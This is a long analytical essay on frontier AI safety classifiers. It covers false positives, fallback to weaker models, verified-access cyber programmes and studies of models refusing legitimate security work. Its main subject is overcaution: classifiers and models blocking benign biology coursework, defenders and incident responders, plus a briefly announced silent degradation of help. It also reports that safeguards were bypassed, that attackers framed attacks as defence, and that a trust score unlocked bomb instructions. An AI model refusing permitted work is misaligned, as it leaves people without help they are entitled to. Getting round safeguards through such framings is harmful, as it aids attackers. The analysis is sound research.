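On the day of the launch, an Anthropic representative told Fortune (2026) that some benign requests might be blocked initially and that the company was working on improvements. Users soon complained. OffSeq's *Fable 5 is unusable at this point* reproduces a complaint from a user who was researching software security and insisted that the work was not offensive. The user received a notice that the safeguards had "flagged something in this session", but it did not specify what. The user suspected Anthropic of trying to draw researchers into paid plans. A simpler explanation is that the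 classifiers were designed to cover this kind of dual-use work.

The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad. A small unofficial test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, supports him. It put 120 questions from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions, to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, and Opus answered all of them.

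| Subject | Questions Fable 5 blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

The test's headline false-positive rate of 36% depends on its mix of subjects, since half of the questions came from the four subjects that Fable blocked. The test also treats the blocked biology questions as errors, although Anthropic had announced that most biology requests would fall back to a less capable model. The test does show how much ordinary coursework this policy affected, including a question about natural selection in giraffes.

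That example also counts against the guess that the classifiers just match dangerous keywords. The blocked question about tall giraffes contains no obvious ones, whereas the computer-security questions, which are likely to mention attacks, all got through. But there were only 15 computer-security questions, so the true rate of blocking in that field could be as high as about 20%. The security company 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware past the cyber classifiers, and found that they responded to the broader pattern of an operation once enough pieces had appeared, not only to risky words. The biology classifier seems to have reacted to the subject of a question, and the cyber classifiers to what the user was trying to do.

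Another dispute concerned safeguards that users could not see. The programmer Willison (2026) quoted the original system card, in which Anthropic said that Fable would give less effective help with requests about frontier AI development, without telling the user, instead of sending those requests to a less capable model. Anthropic might do this by altering the prompt or the model's internal activity, for example. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison believed it was the first time the company had announced silent interventions of this kind. Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who argued that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific and technological progress.

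A benign researcher could have mistaken the hidden restriction for a limit of the model and published misleading results. By 11 June, Anthropic had revised the system card and replaced the hidden safeguards with a visible fallback.

### Suspension and retuning

The US government imposed export controls on both models on 12 June, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The order required Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

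Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the Amazon technique led Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same code. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging.

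By Anthropic's own account, then, blocking this technique prevented little harm and hindered benign programmers. Anthropic justifies the blocking as part of a "safety margin", meaning that it deliberately sets the classifiers to block requests that are probably benign, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past them reaches only harmless material. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Many false positives therefore resulted from a deliberate choice rather than classification errors. The argument is reasonable for jailbreaks that gain an attacker a little at a time, but a universal jailbreak would also get past the margin.

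Biology fallbacks, by contrast, have become less common. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026), they fell by about 85% in the company's tests after it rewrote the rules from which the classifier learns, consulted experts and retrained it. Everyday health questions and coursework now mostly stay on Fable, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back.

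The size of the cut roughly shows how imprecise the original classifier was. If the new classifier still catches everything it should, at least 85 of every 100 earlier biology fallbacks in the tests were unnecessary even by Anthropic's standards. The other 15 would include legitimate scientists doing dual-use research. Anthropic had accepted the imprecision because waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

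### Fallback compared with refusal

For a benign user, an answer from Opus 4.8 is usually better than a refusal. Anthropic also offers Opus 4.8 directly, so an adversary whom Fable refused could put the same question to Opus. As long as the weaker model is freely available, refusal prevents hardly any more harm than fallback.

How much harm either response prevents depends on the capability gap between the two models. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. The system card's results are more mixed. The table compares Opus 4.8 with Mythos 5, whose results show what Fable could do without its safeguards.

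| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Reduction with Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a full working exploit for Firefox's JavaScript engine | 88.4% | 8.8% | 90% |
| Complete the steps towards an exploit for Chrome's engine | 78% | 40% | 49% |
| Find a flaw that crashes open-source software | 80.0% | 61.5% | 23% |
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% | 7% |

Fallback removes most of the model's ability to write the Firefox exploits but very little of its ability to reproduce known flaws. In the threshold rule from the first section, these reductions affect r, the share of harm that a restriction prevents. Suppose wrongly using fallback does 0.1 units of harm to a benign user, and an unrestricted adversary does 50. If we use the reductions as estimates of r, fallback is justified when the chance that the user is hostile is above 0.2% for the Firefox task and above about 3%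 for reproducing a known flaw.

Opus 4.8 also has safeguards, which should reduce what an adversary gets from it, but they are much weaker than Fable's. The automated red-teamer completed 57% of its simple attack tasks on Opus 4.8 with the usual safeguards on. An adversary who wanted help with such tasks could use Opus from the start.

Fallback harms benign users most on long tasks. Anthropic found that Fable's lead over its other models grows with the length and complexity of a task, and a long task also gives the classifiers more chances to make a mistake. If they wrongly flag one request in a thousand, independently, as in the first section's example, an agent that makes 200 requests has about an 18% chance of at least one false positive, after which Opus may do the rest of the work.

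The handover can also lose information. If a flag interrupts a streamed answer, which the API sends as the model writes it, the substitute continues from Fable's text but does not receive Fable's reasoning or tool calls. If the answer isn't streamed, the substitute starts again without the partial answer.

Without fallback, a flagged request can stop a long task. The exam-question test ran Fable through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and each flag produced an error instead of an answer from Opus. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* warns that one such error could halt a larger job shared among several agents.

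### Later models and scores "with fallback"

The substitute has to be weaker than the main model in the field that the classifier protects, so Anthropic now chooses it by subject. Fable's flagged biology requests go to the newer Opus 5, while its flagged cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also send potentially higher-risk cyber requests to Opus 4.8. Opus 5 answers biology questions itself under safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.8, but the more capable Opus 5.5 sends dual-use biology questions to Opus 5.

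Attempts to extract either model's private reasoning are refused outright, presumably because a weaker model's reasoning would also be worth copying. Anthropic also wrote that it was using signals of an account's trustworthiness to reduce false positives on these models. The same request could then be sent to a weaker model for one user but not for another, much as GPT-6 Astra's refusals depend on the account.

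Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the company's newest cyber safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives than before. Part of the reduction comes from a policy change that lets users search for software flaws with Fable 5.1 but still bars them from developing exploits. This fits the table, where Opus 4.8 came much closer to Mythos 5 at finding flaws than at exploiting them in Firefox. In its safety assessment of Fable 5.1, Anthropic counted a blocked use as a false positive only if it did not intend to block that use, so stopping a benign researcher from developing an exploit would not count. Fable 5.1's classifiers are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

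Fallback also complicates comparisons between models, because one score can include answers from two models. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 "with fallback to Claude Opus 4.8" scored four points above Opus 4.8 on the Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark from Artificial Analysis. If Opus had answered a fifth of the questions for Fable, Fable's average lead on the rest would have been five points.

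A tester who leaves fallback off may get a very different result. Without fallback, a request that Fable declines ends in a refusal in the evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). If the tester marks refusals as wrong, the version of Fable 5 in the June exam test would score zero on the high-school biology questions, because Opus 4.8 answered all of them in that test.

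## Looser limits for verified users: OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

OpenAI and Anthropic both relax their cyber restrictions for people who prove who they are and what work they do. The programmes are mainly for security professionals, whose ordinary work sets off the monitors on Codex and Claude. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and now runs it as two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 2026.

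### Why proof of identity can change the answer

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) justified the programme by pointing to the ambiguity of dual-use requests such as "find vulnerabilities in my code". Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argued that an adversary can fabricate the chat history, so it cannot resolve this ambiguity. An identity document or a professional certificate is much harder to fake.

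Suppose, for illustration, that one in 50 people who ask for a working exploit of a published flaw is hostile. An identity check is available, and 60% of the benign requesters complete it but only 2% of the hostile ones do. For a user who has passed the check,

odds of hostility = (1 ÷ 49) × (2% ÷ 60%) = 1 ÷ 1,470

so the chance of hostility falls from 2% to about 0.07%. With c = 1, r = 1 and L = 100, the threshold rule from the first section says to restrict anyone above about 1%. Without the check, the operator should refuse everyone who sends this request. With it, the operator should answer verified users and refuse the others.

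The check also raises the chance that an unverified user is hostile to about 4.8%, because most of the benign requesters have left the group and nearly all the adversaries remain. A benign user who has no accepted document is therefore more suspect than before, even though nothing about that user has changed.

The rationale for having several tiers is that more dangerous requests require more evidence. At L = 5,000, the threshold is 0.02%, and the identity check alone no longer justifies an answer. If a review of the user's employer then passed half of the verified benign users and 5% of the verified adversaries, the chance that a user who passed both checks was hostile would fall to about 0.007%, which is below the threshold.

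OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how a user's access level changes the response to actual requests. GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for a published flaw in React, a common tool for building websites, and offered a scanner for affected versions instead. For a member of Trusted Access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but it refused when the member then asked it to run the exploit against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, then available only to a small group, built the attack and reported breaking into a test service. OpenAI had trained this variant mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

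### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

In April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* described OpenAI as shifting from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them. OpenAI introduced the Blue and Red tiers in August. The table is based on OpenAI's current overview of the programme.

| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only |
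| Intended work | Malware analysis, incident response, assessing flaws and checking patches | Authorised penetration testing, red teaming and exploit development |
| General models that refuse less | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier models such as GPT-5.5 | The same models, plus Astra and newer ones such as GPT-6.2 Sol |
| Specialised cyber models | None | GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

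Blue members can therefore use either Astra with the standard safeguards or a less capable model with looser ones, so verification does not give them the strongest model for work that the standard safeguards block. OpenAI says it is working on extending Astra's looser limits to Blue members.

Individual applicants must be at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check. Before the check, they must register a physical security key and switch on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and codes sent by email or text message. Organisations describe their security work and go through a separate review. OpenAI also considers an applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. This criterion can be defended as a judgement about c, because refusing a maintainer of widely used software deprives more people of protection, though it has little to do with whether the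 applicant is hostile.

Approval takes effect only once Daybreak is switched on. In Codex, for instance, the user must do this before sending a request. Members may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and may not pass their access on to customers. In its May announcement, OpenAI said Trusted Access would still block credential theft, the deployment of malware and attacks on other people's systems. Even Red members may encounter refusals, and approval does not exempt anyone from data retention.

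OpenAI does not promise applicants a decision by a particular date. Members who turn off Advanced Account Security or no longer have a qualifying key registered can lose their approval, and must then verify their identity again and reapply. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting page, support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. The company once removed some individuals' Blue access because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not guarantee they would regain access.

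### Anthropic's three tiers

The current version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page sets out who qualifies for what.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Intended work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
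| Main evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | The same, plus proof of offensive security work | The same, plus authority to test critical systems; joint review with the US government |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

All three tiers include Mythos models, with safeguards that vary by tier. Individual researchers can use a Mythos model through the lowest tier, whereas in June Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a small group. Every tier still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, physical damage, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Safeguards in other fields, such as biology, stay in place.

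Anthropic prefers evidence it can check at the source. Individuals need a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A penetration-testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly listed flaw. A smaller firm with neither needs at least a year of business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent client reference or similar document. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough.

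Some grounds for refusal are unrelated to the applicant's intent. In an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page, Anthropic said it considers whether someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Such applicants may be honest about their work and still be refused because of where the capability could end up.

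Organisations must also protect their accounts. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication and new API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, it requires a phishing-resistant login method and no longer allows long-lived keys. Red Team Access also requires background checks and devices that the organisation controls. If an organisation exceeds its cap on approved users in Anthropic's API console, all its workspaces lose the looser limits until it is back within the cap.

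Members must let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse, unless they already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, and one who qualifies only for a lower tier gets that tier while the review continues. Under the earlier, single-tier programme, Anthropic's approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), restricted the looser limits to the uses described in the application.

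Anthropic can also help defenders without deciding whether to trust them with the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when a user can prompt the model directly. Anthropic's Claude Security product instead runs Mythos 5 on a customer's code and returns findings and suggested patches. In the threshold rule, this reduces L, the harm an adversary could do, and leaves p, the chance that the user is hostile, unchanged. The product does not help a penetration tester who needs a working exploit.

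### Trust scores as an early form

Hu, Dong and Huang (2024), in *Trust-Oriented Adaptive Guardrails for Large Language Models*, proposed adjusting a chatbot's limits to a score for each user. The score combines authority-verified trust (AT), which comes from outside organisations, and direct interaction trust (DT), which comes from the user's history with the chatbot:

T = η × AT + (1 − η) × DT

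DT = (a + w × IC + 1) ÷ (a + n × b + 2)

Here a and b count the user's safe and unsafe messages, with recent ones given more weight. IC measures how closely the current message resembles earlier ones, and w sets its influence. The factor n makes unsafe messages count for more than safe ones. For example, if w is 0, n is 5 and messages don't lose weight with age, a new user starts at 0.5, rises to 0.92 after ten safe messages, then drops to 0.65 after one unsafe message.

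The detector classifies messages as safe or unsafe, so its false positives also lower the score. If it often flags a security tester's legitimate work, the tester would lose trust. The IC term could also penalise users who change the subject.

AT is an average of the ratings that outside bodies give the user, weighted by each body's authority. It also depends on how relevant the user's field is to the question, so a chemist's credentials count for little in a question about hacking. The weight η is 1 if a top-ranked authority vouches for the user and 0 if the authority is low-ranked or DT has fallen below a set level. A user with top-ranked backing who starts misbehaving meets both conditions, and the formula has no rule for which takes precedence. If the first does, anyone who steals that user's account gets a score that bad behaviour cannot lower. Repeating the verification after every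 ten high-risk interactions, as Hu and colleagues did, would limit the damage.

They had no access to real user records, so they invented the profiles and ratings. They combined 520 harmful prompts from public collections with 3,000 safe ones and measured how often each system granted an expert's sensitive requests.

| System | Requests granted in the expert's field | Requests granted outside it |
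|---|---|---|
| Trust-score system | 97.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4 | 27.2% | 3.1% |
| Nvidia NeMo | 48.2% | 40.9% |
| Llama Guard, first version | 96.3% | 89.9% |

These results show that the system applied its access rules consistently, but not whether the rules separate benign users from adversaries, because the researchers decided in advance whom to trust. An expert getting an answer to a harmful prompt also counts as a success in the test. In one demonstration, a trust score of 0.95 was enough to unlock instructions for a nitroglycerin bomb. Being a chemist is evidence of skill but only weak evidence of a good reason to ask. Hu and colleagues suggested requiring human approval for catastrophic topics, and Anthropic bans some activities in every tier.

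Wybitul later replaced the single score with credentials specific to each subject. In his example, an identity check would unlock gene-editing protocols, and a biosafety certificate would unlock questions about viral surface proteins. He estimated that even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, and that an identity check would cost under $2 per user. His proposal is untested, but the companies' tiers resemble it more than they resemble a continuous score. Other researchers want to build permissions into the model itself, as *Permit* (2026) does by intervening in the model's internal representations.

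### Stolen accounts and vetted insiders

Verified accounts are valuable to adversaries, who may steal or rent them. In the worked example, answering verified users stops being worthwhile once about 29% of adversaries can use a verified account. Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* argues that physical keys disrupt the trade in stolen accounts. Yubico sells such keys, but its argument holds for phishing, since a thief cannot copy the key through a fake login page. The owner can still lend the key or type in someone else's prompts, and the deterrents to this are monitoring and the owner's verified name on the account.

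The keys also create a new risk that honest members will be locked out of their accounts. Someone who loses all their login methods but has a recovery key must wait 48 hours before completing account recovery. Without a recovery key, they may lose the account permanently.

A vetted employee who turns hostile can misuse the looser limits without stealing an account, and may have the right certificates. For its two higher tiers, Anthropic requires organisations to attest that they run background checks, which should make such misuse less likely. Both companies let administrators of larger organisations limit access to particular staff. But the model cannot verify from a prompt that a target's owner agreed to a test. Looser limits make an insider's hostile requests easier to complete, so the operator depends more on finding misuse afterwards.

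Nobody outside the companies can tell how common either problem is. OpenAI has reported thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organisations. There appear to be no public figures for applications, rejections or cases of abuse at either company, or for approvals at Anthropic. The 60% and 2% in the worked example therefore cannot yet be replaced with measurements.

### Who is left out

OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and Anthropic does not accept digital or temporary paper IDs, according to its identity-verification page. Hobbyists can apply for each company's lowest tier but not the higher ones. A new two-person testing firm may do legitimate work for a year before it qualifies for Red Team Access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described such programmes as a new centre of power in cybersecurity, because AI companies now help decide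 which defenders can use the most advanced capabilities.

Wybitul argued in 2025, before either programme existed in its present form, that verification need not make anyone worse off. If a provider demands it only for requests it would otherwise refuse, users who cannot verify get the same refusal as before. This holds only if the provider does not tighten its default limits. In the worked example, an operator that refuses requests when the chance of hostility exceeds 3% would answer everyone before the check existed, because the chance was 2%. Once the check existed, the chance among unverified users would be 4.8%, so the operator would refuse them. Wybitul proposed manual approval for people who face obstacles to certification. The companies offer other support, though free credits do not help someone who cannot pass the identity check. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for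 securing open-source software, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* reports that local governments, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can register for support.

### Loss of privacy

When Anthropic introduced identity checks in April 2026, TechRadar reported that some users feared the company would store their documents and use them for other purposes. Anthropic says that its contractor Persona holds the ID and selfie, that contracts limit how Persona can use them, and that Anthropic views the records only when needed, such as to review an appeal. This reduces the number of copies but still links a person's legal name to their questions about attack techniques, which Wybitul acknowledged as a surveillance risk.

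Retention matters most to organisations whose data was not previously retained. *Beyond Training*, a 2026 study of AI governance, found that providers already keep logs, for 30 days by default at OpenAI. A security firm may hold details of its clients' unpatched flaws, which could leak from any retained copy. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control.

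### Adversaries who use open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, so identity checks may burden only people who obey them. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in his own product, only for the safeguards to stop the work partway through. He objected to handing over his passport, giving up any exemption from data retention and waiting for an approval that might not come. Instead he used open-weight models such as GLM 5.3, which confirmed a flaw and helped him fix it. This is one person's account, but an attacker could have used the same models.

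The objection implies a lower r, the share of harm that a restriction prevents. If an open model gave adversaries 90% of the help they wanted, r would be at most 0.1, and the threshold in the worked example would rise from 1% to about 9%. Unverified users, whose chance of hostility is 4.8%, would then fall below the threshold, so the operator should answer them too. Verification is easier to justify for tasks that open models cannot yet do.

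In February, OpenAI predicted that many providers would soon offer models with strong cyber capabilities, including open-weight ones, and gave this as a reason to equip defenders first. Anthropic likewise said its early release of Mythos gave selected organisations time to fix flaws before attackers had similar models. This argument supports checks on the newest capabilities, but because the head start is temporary, it also implies lifting those checks as open models catch up. OpenAI still requires Daybreak approval for looser limits on GPT-5.5, which it released in April 2026.

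## When defenders are mistaken for attackers: evidence from a cyber defence competition

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how often its safeguards stop legitimate security work. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured something close to this for an earlier generation of models. They work at Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers. They analysed 2,390 conversations, each with one prompt and one reply, from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every user was an authorised defender, so the models' refusal rate is a false-positive rate if one judges by the person rather than the request.

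### How often the models refused

The study covered three models from 2024: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. Together they refused 291 prompts, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. Refusal rates varied more between tasks than between models.

| Task | Prompts refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing off weaknesses in advance) | 43.8% |
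| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Software labelled the replies by searching for typical phrases, such as statements of inability, references to policy and warnings about misuse. The researchers counted outright refusals, deflections and vague answers as refusals. One search pattern matches any reply containing "potentially malicious", so the software could have counted a full and helpful answer about malware as a refusal. This may have inflated the refusal figure for malware analysis in particular.

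To check the labels, three of the researchers read 200 replies. The software agreed with their majority verdict on 80% of them, but it labelled 50% as refusals, while the readers labelled 35%. The software found refusals in only 12.2% of the full data, so the 200 replies can hardly be a random sample, and the check doesn't support Campbell and colleagues' conclusion that their published rates are upper bounds. If the researchers chose 100 replies that the software had labelled as refusals and 100 that it had not, then 65 of the first hundred and five of the second were real refusals. Applying those shares to all 2,390 conversations gives a refusal rate of 12.3%. The overall figure may therefore be close to correct, even though about a third of the recorded refusals were not refusals.

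The rates for single tasks are less reliable. Campbell and colleagues do not give the number of prompts per task, and 43.8% could be as few as seven out of 16. The figure for hardening is also strange, because this is the most plainly protective work on the list. The software put each prompt in the first category whose keywords it matched, and it checked for malware, vulnerabilities and incidents before hardening. A hardening prompt that mentioned an exploit would have gone into another category.

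### Attack words explain few of the refusals

Campbell and colleagues listed 11 words that attackers use, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell". The models refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained one of these words and 11.2% of the rest, a ratio of 2.72. Under a chi-square test, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance is less than one in 1,000. The test assumes that the prompts are independent, but students on the same team probably sent similar ones, so the true probability is likely to be higher.

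*Defensive Refusal Bias* describes the prompts without attack words as "semantically equivalent", but the researchers did not match each one with a prompt that had them. Students who wrote "exploit" were probably asking for riskier things on average, and some of the difference must come from that.

The published rates imply that only about 118 prompts contained any of the 11 listed words, and that the models refused about 36 of those. The other refusals, about 255 or 88% of the total, were of prompts with none of these words. Even making the models ignore the words completely would therefore prevent few of the refusals.

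The researchers then trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing scores 0.5. A classifier that used only the presence of attack words or claims of authorisation scored 0.572. One that used embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, scored 0.827. Campbell and colleagues inferred that the models refuse prompts that are close in meaning to harmful content, rather than simply matching keywords. Campbell's (2026) post on Scale's website, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, gave the cruder explanation that the models rely heavily on "surface-level lexical cues".

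The paper's explanation fits the data better, but the test is not conclusive. Embeddings also reflect wording, so the better classifier may have detected attack vocabulary outside the researchers' short list. A word that appears in only 5% of prompts can also nearly triple the risk of refusal while adding almost nothing to the AUC. Under either explanation, the models were reacting to a poor proxy for intent.

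### When users said they were authorised

Some students said in their prompts that they were on the "blue team" (the defending side), that their work was authorised or that they were taking part in a competition. The models refused 21.8% of these prompts, compared with 11.6% of the others. When these prompts also contained an attack word, the models refused 50.0% of them, compared with 28.7% of prompts with an attack word but no such statement.

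These results come from few cases. The published rates imply that about 5% of prompts mentioned authorisation, which gives roughly 25 to 30 refusals. The 50.0% figure appears to be five refusals out of ten prompts. The software also counted phrases such as "our network" as signs of authorisation, and many people would use such phrases without meaning to claim permission.

Students may also have mentioned their authorisation mainly when they knew a request sounded bad. To rule this out, Campbell and colleagues had the refused prompts rewritten without mentioning authorisation and sent them again. The refusal rate for the set fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, a difference of about ten prompts. They present this as causal evidence that mentioning authorisation increased refusals.

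The experiment lacks a control, because the refused prompts were not resent in their original wording. A chatbot's replies usually vary from one attempt to the next, so some of these prompts would probably have succeeded the second time without any change. A control would have shown how much of the fall in refusals was due to this. The prompts that the models answered at first were not sent again either, so none of them could become refusals. In the published example, a student asked Llama for a tool that tries default passwords on every web application on a network, for a "competition try-out" to train "cyber athletes". Llama answered a rewritten prompt that called the event a "challenge" and still gave improving skills as the reason. Llama evidently reacted to small changes in wording, but both versions state an innocent purpose.

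Campbell and colleagues offer two explanations for why claiming authorisation might backfire. The justification may mark the request as sensitive, or the models may have learned that people who claim permission are often trying to get round safeguards. The second explanation has some support from CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, which reports that attackers in recent AI-enabled breaches tricked models into treating their work as legitimate defence. Campbell and colleagues did not test either explanation. Their study gives good reason to doubt that claiming authorisation helps, but only weak evidence that it hurts.

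In principle, an unverified claim of authorisation could count against the user. If 5% of benign prompts and, as an illustrative figure, 20% of hostile ones made the claim, it would multiply the odds of hostility by four. If one user in 10,000 is hostile, the claim raises the probability to about four in 10,000. That is still below the first section's threshold of 0.1%, or 10 in 10,000, which applies when the harm is 1,000 times as great as that of a wrong restriction. The claim could therefore justify slightly more suspicion, but not a refusal on its own.

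Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, conclude that stated intent should not decide whether a model refuses a request. In their example, three leading models were asked to collect files with passwords from a company's cloud storage and then erase the logs. All three refused or complied depending on how the request was introduced, though the actions were identical. Linder and colleagues, most of them at the security company Irregular, propose judging a request by its technical content instead: how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the answer supplies, how much it helps defenders and how often legitimate users ask for such things.

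Campbell and colleagues instead want models to reason about intent. But they also want authorisation to reach the model as a checked signal from the surrounding system, not as text in a prompt, which narrows the disagreement. Verified access attempts to provide this. A content-based rule would treat two users with the same request consistently, but it would still refuse a malware analyst whose job requires the dangerous answer.

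### What the competition could not measure

The study included no attackers, so it cannot show what the refusals prevented, but it does limit how strongly a refusal could indicate that a user is hostile. Even if the three models had refused every attacker, a refusal would multiply the odds of hostility by only 1 ÷ 0.122, or about 8. If one in 50 people asking such questions were hostile, at least six out of seven refusals would go to defenders. That could still be worthwhile for requests whose answers would do great harm, but most requests for help hardening a server are not of that kind.

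The effect of the refusals on the students' performance is also unknown. Campbell and colleagues include a comparison of each team's refusal rate with its competition score in their methods, but report no result. A student who was refused could reword the prompt or look up the answer. The researchers point out that an autonomous defensive agent may be unable to do either, so a refusal could leave a system exposed while the agent reports that the job is done.

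Newer models appear to refuse fewer plainly benign requests. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) put 150 real questions from an online security forum to eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models answered nearly all the benign questions in full. On the 50 ambiguous questions, whose purpose or authorisation was unclear, they gave full answers in 75.3% of cases. The rest were refusals, partial answers or blocks by the provider.

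An earlier refusal made another more likely. When Yang and colleagues inserted two invented refusals of the same question into the conversation, full answers to the ambiguous questions fell to 57.8%, while those to benign questions stayed at 397 out of 400. Conversations that worked through a task in steps did reduce full answers to benign requests, from 199 to 180 out of 200. A defender who repeats a refused request in the same conversation may therefore do worse than one who starts a new conversation.

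The two studies define a mistake differently, so their error rates can't be compared directly. One question in the forum set came from someone who said they were testing their own website and wanted login attempts to appear to come from many addresses. Yang's experts decided that a model should refuse it. If a student had asked the same thing during the competition, Campbell and colleagues would have counted a refusal as a false positive.

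The competition study also measured only the models' replies and included no separate system that changes a user's restrictions. In current products, a classifier outside the model often decides whether to block a request. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports classifier blocks and model refusals separately for Claude Opus 5 on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous. The provider's classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. A test of the model alone would therefore have missed nearly three-quarters of the over-refusal (refusing requests that deserve an answer). The newer results suggest that models' judgement has improved, but this does not help a user whose request the classifier has already blocked.

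### Refusals during a real intrusion

In July 2026 an AI-driven attack breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff wanted AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and exploit code. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own machines. The disclosure does not name the commercial models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

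Unlike in the Hugging Face incident, the models in the competition refused no requests for log analysis. The students may have asked how to search logs, whereas Hugging Face had to submit the attacker's own commands. The safeguards had also changed since 2024. The zero in the table therefore does not guarantee that a company can get its logs analysed in an emergency.

David Bianco of Cisco Talos, the network company's security research group, used this incident as the main example in *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026). The title is his term for the time defenders lose when safeguards obstruct legitimate work. Some of his details differ from the first-hand accounts. He wrote that the switch to GLM-5.2 delayed the response. Hugging Face reported no delay and said that its AI analysis took hours where such work usually takes days, though the blocked attempts must have taken some time. He also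 attributed the intrusion to one unreleased OpenAI model, whereas OpenAI (2026) reported that several models were involved, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither discrepancy affects his central point that safeguards blocked a defender during an emergency.

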